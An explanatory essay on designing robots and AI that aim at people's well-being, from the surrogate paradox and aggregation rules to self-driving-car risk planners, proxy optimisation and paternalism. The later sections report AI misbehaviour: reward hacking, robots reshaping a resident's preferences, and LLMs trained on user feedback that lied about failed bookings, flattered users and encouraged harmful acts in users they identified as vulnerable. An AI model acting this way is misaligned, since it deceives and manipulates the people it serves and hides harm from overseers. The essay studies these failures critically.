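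| Effect of one point of cheerfulness on life satisfaction | +0.05 | +1 | +0.24 |
| Effect of chats on life satisfaction | +0.05 | −1 | −0.16 |

On average, the chats make people more cheerful, and cheerfulness makes them more satisfied. Multiplying the two average effects predicts a gain of 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144 points, but the chats lower average life satisfaction by 0.16 points. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that even a strong correlation between a signal and an outcome does not make the signal a good surrogate. In this example, the designers could avoid the mistake by recording who has visitors and fitting the model separately for each group, but they would have to know that visitors mattered.

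An action can also harm someone without worsening any signal. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes cases in which a treatment makes nobody's signal worse, and a better signal harms nobody, yet the treatment harms some people. A beeping reminder might help every resident to take tablets that are good for her, while the noise makes one woman with sensitive hearing miserable. According to *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026), researchers have worked out limits on how many people a treatment can harm in this way despite a favourable signal. Those limits would help a manufacturer decide whether to sell the robot, but they would not identify the woman it harms.

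The robot can correct part of the model by observing her. Within weeks, it could learn that beeping upsets her more than it upsets other people. But it could not learn by observing her how much a calmer morning improves her life over the following year, because it would get only one such result a year. For that, it has to assume she resembles the people in the data, and a nurse who knows her well may be the first to notice if she doesn't.

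## How should effects on several people be combined?

Most of the medication robot's choices affect people besides the resident. When it rings the nurse, another patient may have to wait. To judge whether the call is worthwhile, the robot must compare what the resident gains with what the other patient loses. It needs a common unit for their well-being and a rule for combining the amounts.

### Can anyone compare two people's well-being?

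Suppose residents X and Y both rate their lives at 7. Surveys show that people use such scales differently, so X's 7 may describe a better life than Y's. Some economists have also worried that no evidence could ever settle whether it does. *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) opens with an 1871 passage by William Stanley Jevons, who wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another. If X felt everything a thousand times more strongly than Y, she would make the same choices as he does, so nobody would discover the difference.

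Lionel Robbins made this doubt famous in the 1930s. In a 1938 article, he retold a story in which an official explained utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin, who replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but saw no scientific way to prove him wrong. He did not dismiss comparisons of people's happiness as meaningless, according to an article on Mises Wire. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but regarded this as an ethical assumption. Most economists drew the stronger conclusion that people cannot know one another's minds, according to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*.

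In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) replied that people compare themselves with others all the time, by imagining what it would be like to have another person's life, tastes and upbringing. This assumes that people who are alike in all relevant ways would feel much the same. Harsanyi thought we need a similar assumption to believe that other people have feelings at all. On his view, the more we know about individuals, the less these comparisons depend on value judgements.

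His reply is convincing for large differences, since nobody seriously doubts that a broken hip is worse for X than a late cup of tea is for Y. Doubt about comparing people matters when the stakes are closer, and even Bentham felt it. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009) quotes his remark that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". Bentham added people's happiness together anyway, because he thought political reasoning would be impossible otherwise.

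Designers could avoid the problem by scoring each person's worst possible outcome as 0 and their best as 1. But then someone whose worst possible outcome is a cold meal would have as much influence on the robot's choice as someone who risks a stroke.

### Harsanyi's theorem

A common unit does not show that the robot should add people's well-being together. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Mill, Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted. Harsanyi derived it from three conditions:

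- Each person ranks risky options by expected utility.
- The moral ranking, which here is the robot's, also follows expected utility.
- If everyone is indifferent between two options, the moral ranking is indifferent too.

It follows that the moral value W of an outcome is a weighted sum of people's utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

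The theorem does not determine the weights. Giving everyone equal weight also requires assuming that people's units of utility are comparable and that it makes no moral difference who gets which utility.

A case with two residents shows why the conditions lead to addition. Write W(1, 0) for the value of an outcome in which X has utility 1 and Y has 0. One coin gives (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails. Another coin gives (1, 1) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. With either coin, each resident has a half chance of getting 1, so both are indifferent between the coins. The robot must therefore be indifferent as well:

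½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1) = ½W(1, 1) + ½W(0, 0)

If W(0, 0) is 0, then W(1, 1) = W(1, 0) + W(0, 1), so benefiting both residents is worth exactly as much as benefiting X alone plus benefiting Y alone.

An egalitarian can reject the third condition. The second coin always leaves the residents equal and the first never does, so an egalitarian might prefer the second even though neither resident cares which coin the robot tosses.

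The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second condition in 1967. Suppose the nurse can visit only X or Y, and the two visits would do equal good. Under expected utility, tossing a coin is no better than choosing X. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Y a fair chance. In the two-person rescue runs, a coin toss would have stopped the robot from dithering, and by Diamond's argument it can also be fairer.

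Amartya Sen questioned whether the utilities added up in the theorem measure how well off people are, since they represent preferences between risky options. If X prefers four pleasant hours for certain to an even chance of ten or none, four hours must have more than half the utility of ten for her. A hedonist might say that four hours contain only 40% of the pleasure and that X is just cautious. The designers would need a further argument that these utilities are amounts of well-being.

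### Three rules for one choice

The simplest rule is to choose the action with the largest sum of gains. Another, maximin, is to choose the action that leaves the worst-off person as well off as possible. A compromise gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off, for instance by adding the square roots of everyone's well-being levels. A rise from 2 to 3 then adds 0.32 to the total, while a rise from 8 to 9 adds only 0.17.

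Suppose X and Y share a robot, and their well-being is 8 and 2 respectively on a scale with no upper limit. The robot can spend the afternoon helping X with her memoirs (action A), which gives X 6 points and Y nothing, or divide the afternoon between them (action B), which gives X 2 points and Y 3. The rule's choice is in bold.

| Rule | Action A (X 14, Y 2) | Action B (X 10, Y 5) |
|---|---|---|
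| Sum of gains | **6** | 5 |
| Level of the worst-off person | 2 | **5** |
| Sum of square roots | 5.16 | **5.40** |
| Sum of gains, with X's scale corrected | 4 | **4.33** |

In the last row, X stretches her scale by half, so 1.5 of her points are worth one of Y's. Measured in Y's points, her gains shrink to 4 and 1.33, and the plain sum now favours B too. The sum favours A only if one of X's points is worth more than three-quarters of one of Y's. An observer who saw the robot choose B could not tell whether its designers cared about the worse off or had corrected X's scale.

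The rules are vulnerable to different mistakes. Suppose X gives every answer 9 points too high. Her gains are the same, so the sum does not change. But her true level is then −1, and the maximin rule switches to action A, because action B would leave her at 1 while A would leave nobody below 2. The square-root rule depends on where the scale's zero is set. If both residents stood 10 points higher, at 18 and 12, it would also choose A, by 8.36 to 8.35.

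Each rule has unattractive results even when the measurements are perfect. A robot that maximizes the sum would leave Y at 2 as long as X gains enough. A robot that follows maximin would deny X any benefit, however large, to give Y a hundredth of a point.

When outcomes are uncertain, the square-root rule can lead the robot to choose an option with less expected benefit for the only person affected. Suppose Y is at 0 and can have either 2 points for certain or an even chance of 5 points or nothing, and nobody else is affected. The gamble gives him higher expected well-being, at 2.5, but the rule values it at ½ × √5 = 1.12 and the certain gain at √2 = 1.41, so the robot would choose the certain gain. The designers could instead take the square root of each person's expected level, but the robot would then be indifferent between Harsanyi's two coins, although one of them is certain to produce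 an unequal outcome.

### Dividing risk on the road

A self-driving car faces these trade-offs all the time, since leaving more room for a lorry can mean passing closer to a cyclist. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that computes them. It defines a road user's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. Harm H runs from 0 to 1:

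Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here m and v are the masses and speeds of road users A and B, α is the angle between their directions, and Δv_A is how much the crash changes A's velocity. The team estimated the coefficients c from American crash records, separately for people inside and outside vehicles. If a 1,500 kg car hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 28.6 km/h and the car's by 1.4 km/h. The team deliberately left age and gender out of the model.

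The planner works in a loop:

1. It generates many possible paths and calculates every road user's risk on each.
2. It sets aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless no others are left.
3. It gives each remaining path a cost for risk, discomfort and delay. In an emergency with no acceptable path, only risk counts.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost for one time step, then plans again.

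The risk part of the cost is

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where the w's are weights and the terms are as follows:

- J_B is the average risk of all road users, which corresponds to the sum rule.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- J_M is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. Geisslinger and colleagues take this idea from Rawls.
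- J_R is the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, multiplied by their share of responsibility. Subtracting it gives their safety less weight.

The team ran 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights, comparing their ethical planner with a selfish one, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the car faced about as much risk with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, while pedestrians and cyclists faced much less. But the harm to pedestrians and cyclists in simulated crashes was similar with both planners. There were few crashes, so this is weak evidence either way. The other road users could not react to the car, so the team did not test J_R. In 2023, the Technical University of Munich (TUM) announced plans to try the software on real roads.

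Giving equal weight to the average risk and the difference in risk can make the planner favour equality too much. Suppose a passenger has a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist 0.05. The average is 0.03 and the difference is 0.04, so they add up to 0.07. Another path raises the passenger's risk to 0.05 and leaves the cyclist's unchanged. The average rises to 0.05 but the difference falls to zero, so the total is 0.05. If the other terms are the same, the planner chooses the second path because its total is lower, even though that path multiplies the passenger's risk by five and benefits nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A designer could avoid it in this example by giving the average more than twice the weight of the difference.

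Averaging also gives a risk to one person less weight when more people are nearby. On a street with one pedestrian, a risk of 0.05 to him adds 0.025 to J_B if the car's own risk is zero. If 48 other people are nearby and at no risk, the same risk to him adds only 0.001. The penalty for delay does not shrink as the crowd grows, so the planner may accept a greater risk to him to save time when the street is crowded.

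Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) also criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. They objected that it takes some principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other, according to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. Maximin may be one of the principles taken out of context, since Rawls meant it for the basic institutions of a society, not for individual driving decisions. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the final weights to a future social consensus. Paulo and Kirchmair have since written a book arguing that the public has to decide whom self-driving cars should save, according to Hölzer's (2025) review, *Enter Technico*.

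### Newer planners

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used the average, equality and worst-harm terms to train a program by trial and error in simulations of real traffic, then tested it on 75 new scenarios. With the strictest limit on risk, the average risk to others was 0.071 for the ethical version, 0.099 for a selfish version and 0.398 for a standard program with no such limit. The ethical version's own car was also safer, with a risk of 0.029 compared with 0.041 for the selfish version's.

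Li and Okhrin's results only weakly support their conclusion that considering others also protects the car. With the loosest limit, the selfish version's car was safer, and the differences were small compared with the variation between results. When they trained a simpler program under the strictest limit, the ethical version put others at more risk than the selfish version did (0.213 compared with 0.158). A program can still drive unfairly if it fails to learn from a fair cost function.

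Tolksdorf and colleagues add that two road users can face different risks from the same manoeuvre. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may detect that it has enough room, but the other driver does not know what the car is about to do. Their planner estimates the risk from each road user's point of view. They compared three versions of it. The egoistic version minimises only the car's risk, the altruistic version minimises only other people's risk, and the collective version minimises the average of the two, which is essentially the plain sum rule.

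In 683 simulated scenarios, the collective version accepted 7.5 to 8.7% more risk to its own car than the egoistic version did, and reduced the risk to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%. The altruistic version had the highest total risk, because it put its own car at considerable risk without making others much safer than the collective version did. These percentages may not hold in real traffic, because the other vehicles followed fixed paths and the researchers set their drivers' uncertainty by hand.

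### Who counts?

These planners add up risks to road users, so a full bus apparently counts the same as a single cyclist. A home robot can leave people out too. Cloos limits the first Utilibot to one user because it would need a separate health profile for each person it monitored. This limit is sensible for a prototype, but it means a visitor could slip on a wet kitchen floor without affecting the robot's score. At a minimum, the robot could use average risks for anyone it doesn't know.

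People affected later are even easier to overlook. If a robot encourages a resident to ask for antibiotics she doesn't need, it helps resistant bacteria spread and may harm people she will never meet. The robot cannot trace such effects, but public-health experts could estimate the average harm of an unnecessary course of antibiotics. The designers could then subtract that harm from the benefit to the resident.

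Bentham argued that animals matter morally because they can suffer, whether or not they can reason. The harm scale of Geisslinger and colleagues covers only humans, so running over a dog counts as no harm unless it endangers a person. Li and Okhrin cite the Moral Machine experiment, a large survey in which people tended to favour saving humans over animals. But a robot can put humans first and still give animals some weight. A hedonist robot should take into account the distress it would cause by shutting the resident's cat in a cupboard. The cat can't rate how it feels, so the robot would have to rely on signs such as yowling and scratching.

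### Should a robot favour its user?

A robot could count everyone's well-being and still give extra weight to its user's. It usually knows her best, so the residents of a building may all get better care if each robot looks after one person than if every robot tries to help everybody. The user also tells the robot private things, for example that she sometimes skips her tablets, and she may stop confiding in it if it uses them to give other people priority over her. An impartial robot would also help nobody if buyers refused it, as research on self-driving cars suggests they might.

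These reasons are about well-being, so they support favouring the user only as far as it makes people better off overall. Suppose each of ten residents has a robot that gives its user three times the normal weight, and calling the nurse would raise the user's well-being by 4 points but lower another resident's by 10. The robot calls, because 3 × 4 is more than 10. If every robot does this once and the losses are spread evenly, each resident gains 4 points and loses 10. They would all be better off with impartial robots. But a resident who switched to one on her own would give up her 4 points and still be harmed by the other robots' calls, so she has a reason to keep the partial robot unless everyone else switches too.

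The unfairness is worse if some people have no robot. A neighbour without one would bear the burden of other people's calls and never benefit from one of her own. Geisslinger and colleagues have the same concern about cars that put their own occupants first, which could leave pedestrians and cyclists at higher risk.

The robot could instead act as the resident's advocate and leave the nurse to decide between patients, much as a lawyer argues for one client before an impartial judge. It could spend its own time on her as she likes, but it would have to report her condition truthfully. Otherwise, a robot trying to do the best for her would soon learn to exaggerate her symptoms, for example by reporting every headache as a possible stroke.

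## What happens when a robot optimises a measure of well-being?

A robot that exaggerates a resident's symptoms can get a good score without helping her. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, residents who open their pill boxes on time may be healthier than those who don't, because most of them then swallow the tablets. A robot that tries to get as many boxes opened as possible could break this connection.

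Optimising leads to some disappointment even if nothing breaks. Suppose a robot compares 30 actions whose true effects on well-being follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and its estimates contain random errors of the same size. On average, the action with the highest estimate will promise a gain of about 2.9 points and deliver about 1.4, because the robot has selected for lucky errors as well as real benefits. The robot still does some good in this case. Three other failures can leave a person worse off than if it had done nothing:

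- The measure omits something that matters. A robot whose score counts only tablets taken and falls avoided encourages the resident to stay in her chair, and she loses touch with her friends.
- The robot changes the reading without changing the person's state. It asks her to open the pill box and never mentions the tablet.
- The robot changes what the person wants or reports. She becomes so fond of its company that she rates it highly and stops ringing her sister.

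### Goods left out of the measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed incomplete measures mathematically. Their model makes these assumptions:

- A person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
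- The robot's objective, or proxy, includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot keeps improving the proxy until it can go no higher.

If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy must therefore be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final. If the proxy omits friendship, for example, the robot would cut the time the resident spends with friends because that time could go into something that raises the score, even if the robot has no hostility towards friendship.

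Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that ranks content by advertising revenue and quality of engagement, and ignores diversity and the community's well-being. The value of a state is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The same arithmetic applies to a resident whose robot measures only her health and comfort. The starting values are invented, and no attribute can fall below zero.

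| Stage | Health | Comfort | Friendship | Independence | Robot's score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| Later | 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot's score rises at every stage. The resident benefits at first, because she had too little health and comfort, but later loses more than she gained. Designers who tested the robot only in the early months would approve it.

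The loss can be much larger if an omitted attribute can fall much further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any level of total well-being, the robot will eventually push the person below it if the minimum for an omitted attribute is low enough. The proof requires that a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns usually ensure this, because each extra unit of comfort is eventually worth less than the friendship given up for it.

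The result depends on the robot being able to keep optimising indefinitely. According to NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI Meta Review* (2020), a summary of the conference's reviews, one concern was how far the results apply to current real-world settings. The medication robot has only three actions, so it can't redesign the resident's life. A robot that runs the household for years has far more ways to improve the measured parts of the resident's well-being at the expense of the unmeasured parts.

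### A better reading without a better life

Suppose the robot asks the resident once a week how calm she feels, from 0 to 10. She usually says 6, but she says 8 just after her sister has phoned. The robot can raise its score by 2 points by asking right after the call, without affecting her life. A real improvement of even 0.2 points is hard to produce and harder to detect. A robot that learns by trial and error would therefore probably learn to ask after the call long before it found a better way to care for her.

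Engineers call this reward hacking. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a program that learns by maximising reward resembles a hedonistic act utilitarian, and that the old objections to utilitarianism reappear as engineering problems, including reward hacking and badly specified objectives. The comparison works for omitted goods but less well for reward hacking. A utilitarian who moved the question would know that she had achieved nothing, because she wants the resident to be calm, whereas the program is built to maximise the score. Reward hacking is therefore a reason to doubt that a score can stand in for well-being, but not an objection to well-being as the criterion of right action.

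### Changing what the person wants

A measure could be complete and honestly taken and still go wrong, if the robot can alter the preferences behind it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process, the planning model that Cloos chose for Utilibot, to cover this. The ordinary model has one fixed reward function. In theirs, the person has a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. A natural objective is to add up rewards as the person would judge them at the time:

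R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … 

Here s is the state of the world, a is the action, and the numbers mark successive moments. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. He would rate the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. If the system plans at least three steps ahead, it does best by exposing him every time.

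A home robot could do the same thing more slowly. Suppose the resident spends her afternoons with neighbours, which she rates at +4 a day, and would rate an afternoon of talking to the robot at −2. After ten days of persistent conversation, she would come to prefer the robot's company and rate it at +6. Over H days, afternoons with the neighbours total 4H points, and winning her over totals 6(H − 10) − 20, or 6H − 80, which is more once H exceeds 40. A robot that maximises the total would leave her with her neighbours if it planned a month ahead, but would win her over if it planned a year ahead, even though her original rating for every afternoon of that year would be −2.

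Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of cases in which a change of preferences is permanent. If the best long-run average reward is higher with the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. Planning over a shorter period prevents some slow influence but encourages other kinds. For example, a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it gets attention immediately, even though it later loses the user's trust.

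The robot's makers could instead judge every moment by the resident's preferences on the day they installed it. It would then seem to have no reason to change them. But the robot would also ignore any good reason she later found for changing her mind, and it might still make her miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, and the assistant keeps encouraging him. They compare eight objectives in all:

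| Objective | Preferences used to judge each moment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that moment | It pays to make her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Those she had at the start | Her early views become fixed |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | The system cannot help her to improve on them |
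| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at the moment, which the system must leave to develop naturally | The system may have almost nothing left to do |
| Myopic reward | Present ones, looking one step ahead | Influence that works at once still pays |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set she could come to have, none of which may favour inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

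Unambiguous desirability would stop the robot from winning the resident away from her neighbours, because by her original preferences she would be better off if it did nothing. But it could also stop the robot from coaxing the woman who gave up the park into going out again, if she currently dislikes being coaxed. Adapted desires were already a problem for the desire account, and the robot can cause them.

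Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no neat solution, and that designers must either accept a system that does little or decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having settled the theory.

### Language models and users' approval

The best experimental evidence on these failures comes from language models. A language model alone can't hide a pill box or keep someone in a chair, but a care robot that holds conversations may well use a language model.

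Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. Other language models played the users. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, labelled the ones that users especially liked or disliked, trained the model to produce more of the former and fewer of the latter, and repeated the process until approval stopped rising. They did this in four settings:

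- In therapy conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent.
- When a booking failed, it learned to claim that it had succeeded, because users could not see the error.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme views.

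At the start, the model behaved almost entirely acceptably, apart from some of its advice about trying harmful things. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The false booking is the clearest example of a changed reading, because the user is pleased but has no ticket.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. Their descriptions implied that these users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly show the damage, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. If a care robot were trained this way, the susceptible users might be the loneliest residents.

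When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers, but this result means that designers can't rule out manipulation by checking that a system talks about what is good for people.

No real people took part, and the results do not show how often real users would reward such behaviour. Similar training produced the same behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, though these too are old by now.

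OpenAI saw a milder form of the problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its explanation is an informed guess rather than an experimental result.

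OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of. But if Carroll and colleagues are right, a system that aims at long-term satisfaction also has a stronger incentive to change what satisfies people.

### Liking a chatbot and living better

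Randomised studies can test whether a system that people like also benefits them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one language model by adding or subtracting a learned pattern in its internal activity. The versions ranged in manner from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

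On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, but no more helpful. The advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Attachment grew, however. Users of the warm versions were 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, and this difference increased over the month, while they came to feel less understood by the model. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to emotional or social health.

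A robot that aimed at first impressions would therefore choose a warm manner, and one that aimed at attachment would have even more reason to. Neither measure would have shown that the conversations had no detectable benefit. The study does not show that the conversations did harm, either. It covered the general public over one month, and an isolated resident with a robot in her home all day might benefit more or be harmed more.

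Results can look better when well-being is measured on the spot. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), for example, reports that talking to a chatbot raised people's well-being at that moment more than journaling did, especially when the topic was negative. It does not show whether the gain lasts.

There is also evidence that using these systems changes what people want. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a human or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. The 944 people analysed rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI, but talking to it made even those who had wanted a human more willing to choose an AI next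 time. In a 28-day study with 981 people, daily conversations with an AI shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

Shi and colleagues measured preferences, and a shift towards AI might mean only that people had learned it was better than they expected. It would be worse if the new preference replaced human company. The survey *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. However, those users were not randomly assigned, and people may turn to chatbots because their friends are drifting away.

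### Several measures at once

Adding to an incomplete measure can help, but it removes the problem only when the measure covers everything that matters, or when the robot can't change things enough to exploit what is left out. In the example with four goods, if the designers add friendship to the robot's score, the resident ends with about 5.8 each of health, comfort and friendship and no independence. The total of 17.3 is much better than the 14.1 reached without friendship in the score, but still worse than the 18 the resident started with.

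Extra measures help most if they go wrong for different reasons. A robot can time its questions to catch the resident in a good mood, but that won't change the nurse's record of how often the resident goes out. OpenAI had user ratings, automated tests and expert testers, but the first two both missed an update's flattery. None of the automated tests specifically tracked flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the experts felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when the ratings and test results are good.

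How designers combine the measures also matters. If they add them up, a high score on one can offset a low score on another, and each new measure reduces the weight of the rest. They could instead set a minimum for each, so that no amount of comfort makes up for a month without visitors. But a robot can learn to pass a check and still do harm. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips. Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's results on the standard tests.

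### Stopping short of the maximum

A satisficing robot stops when its score is good enough. With a target of 10 in the example, it would stop when all four goods stood at 5, which is the best possible result. With a target of 14, it would take nearly everything from friendship and independence. The remedy assumes that the designers can set the target no higher than the point beyond which raising the score no longer makes the person better off, and they usually don't know where that point is. Satisficing also doesn't prevent tricks. If the target is a calmness rating of 8, the robot can reach it by asking for the rating straight after the sister's call.

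Designers can also limit how far the robot departs from behaviour that people already trust, such as that of experienced nurses. In quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the robot ranks the things a nurse might do by their scores, then picks at random from the top tenth, weighted by how often nurses do them. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it is with a nurse, so the expected harm is at most ten times as great. If nurses lie in one reminder out of 10,000, the robot will lie in at most one out of 1,000, whereas a robot that maximised the score would lie every time if lies scored best.

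This guarantee is only as good as the baseline, and it covers each choice separately. A nurse might reasonably remind a patient twice on one difficult morning, but a robot that did so every morning would be a nuisance, even though no single reminder was unusual. The robot also can't discover anything much better than what nurses already do.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider limiting the robot's results instead of its behaviour. If the robot must leave every omitted good as it found it, any rise in a correctly weighted score is a real gain. In the example, friendship and independence stay at 6, health and comfort rise to 3.7 each, and the total is 19.5. But the robot then has to protect goods that nobody has listed, so some researchers have proposed penalising any large change to the world compared with what would have happened without the robot. For a household robot, even that comparison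 is unclear, because doing nothing is no longer harmless once the resident has relied on its reminders for a year.

### Correction as evidence

Designers can also keep changing the measure as they see its effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a robot is wasteful enough, the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once. But if it lowers an omitted good only to raise a measured one, the designers can measure whichever goods currently matter most relative to the resources needed to raise them, and replace them when that changes. In the example, they would measure health and comfort until all four goods reached 5, then stop. This works only if they can see what the resident is losing, and the robot changes things slowly between reviews and doesn't obstruct them. If they also ban side effects, and each time measure the goods that matter most and least, the process leads to the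 best possible state.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues build correction into the robot's objective. In their "assistance game", the robot's goal is whatever is good for the person, but it starts out uncertain what that is. It treats her choices, complaints and attempts to switch it off as evidence of what is good for her.

A robot with this kind of uncertainty has a reason to let her decide. Suppose it is considering inviting a neighbour round. It believes there is a 0.6 chance that she would like company, which would make the visit worth +4, and a 0.4 chance that she wants to be alone, which would make it worth −5. Asking her first would annoy her, which counts as −1.

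- Invite the neighbour: 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4
- Do nothing: 0
- Ask, and invite only if she agrees: 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 1.4

Asking is best, as it was before mopping the kitchen, but a robot that was certain she wanted company would expect no benefit from asking. The calculation also assumes that she judges correctly. If there were more than about a 23% chance that she would give the wrong answer, the robot would expect to do better by inviting the neighbour without asking. The calculation does not show whether the robot would then be entitled to overrule her.

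The robot can learn only what its hypotheses allow. Suppose its designers considered that the resident might dislike interruptions but not that the tablets might make her dizzy. When she says "stop reminding me", the robot concludes that eight o'clock is a bad time and tries nine. It interprets every further complaint as information about her timetable. Omitting a hypothesis thus causes the same kind of problem as omitting a good from the measure, and the robot may become confident in a wrong answer and stop asking.

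Standard assistance games also assume that the person's preferences are fixed, an assumption Carroll and colleagues criticise in existing methods generally. If the robot can change what she wants, it can also change the evidence. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will tell anyone who reviews the system that he is happy with it. Similarly, a resident who has grown attached to her robot may stop correcting it, and the robot would take her silence as approval. It might be better to ask her sister, who has noticed that the calls have stopped.

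## When should a person's own choice prevail over their estimated good?

Suppose the resident knows the risk of a stroke but refuses her tablets for a week because they make her dizzy. The robot estimates that she would still be better off taking them. If it rings the nurse to change the resident's mind, it is acting paternalistically, which means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. Asking her to turn down the radio while a neighbour sleeps would not be paternalistic, because that is for the neighbour's benefit.

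Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism from hard paternalism. Soft paternalists interfere only when a choice rests on ignorance or confusion. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought it was all right to seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Hard paternalists might also stop a man who knew about the bridge and wanted to cross anyway. If the resident believed her tablets were vitamins, a soft paternalist would let the robot step in, though telling her the truth would probably be enough. Her actual refusal is informed, so only a hard paternalist would override it.

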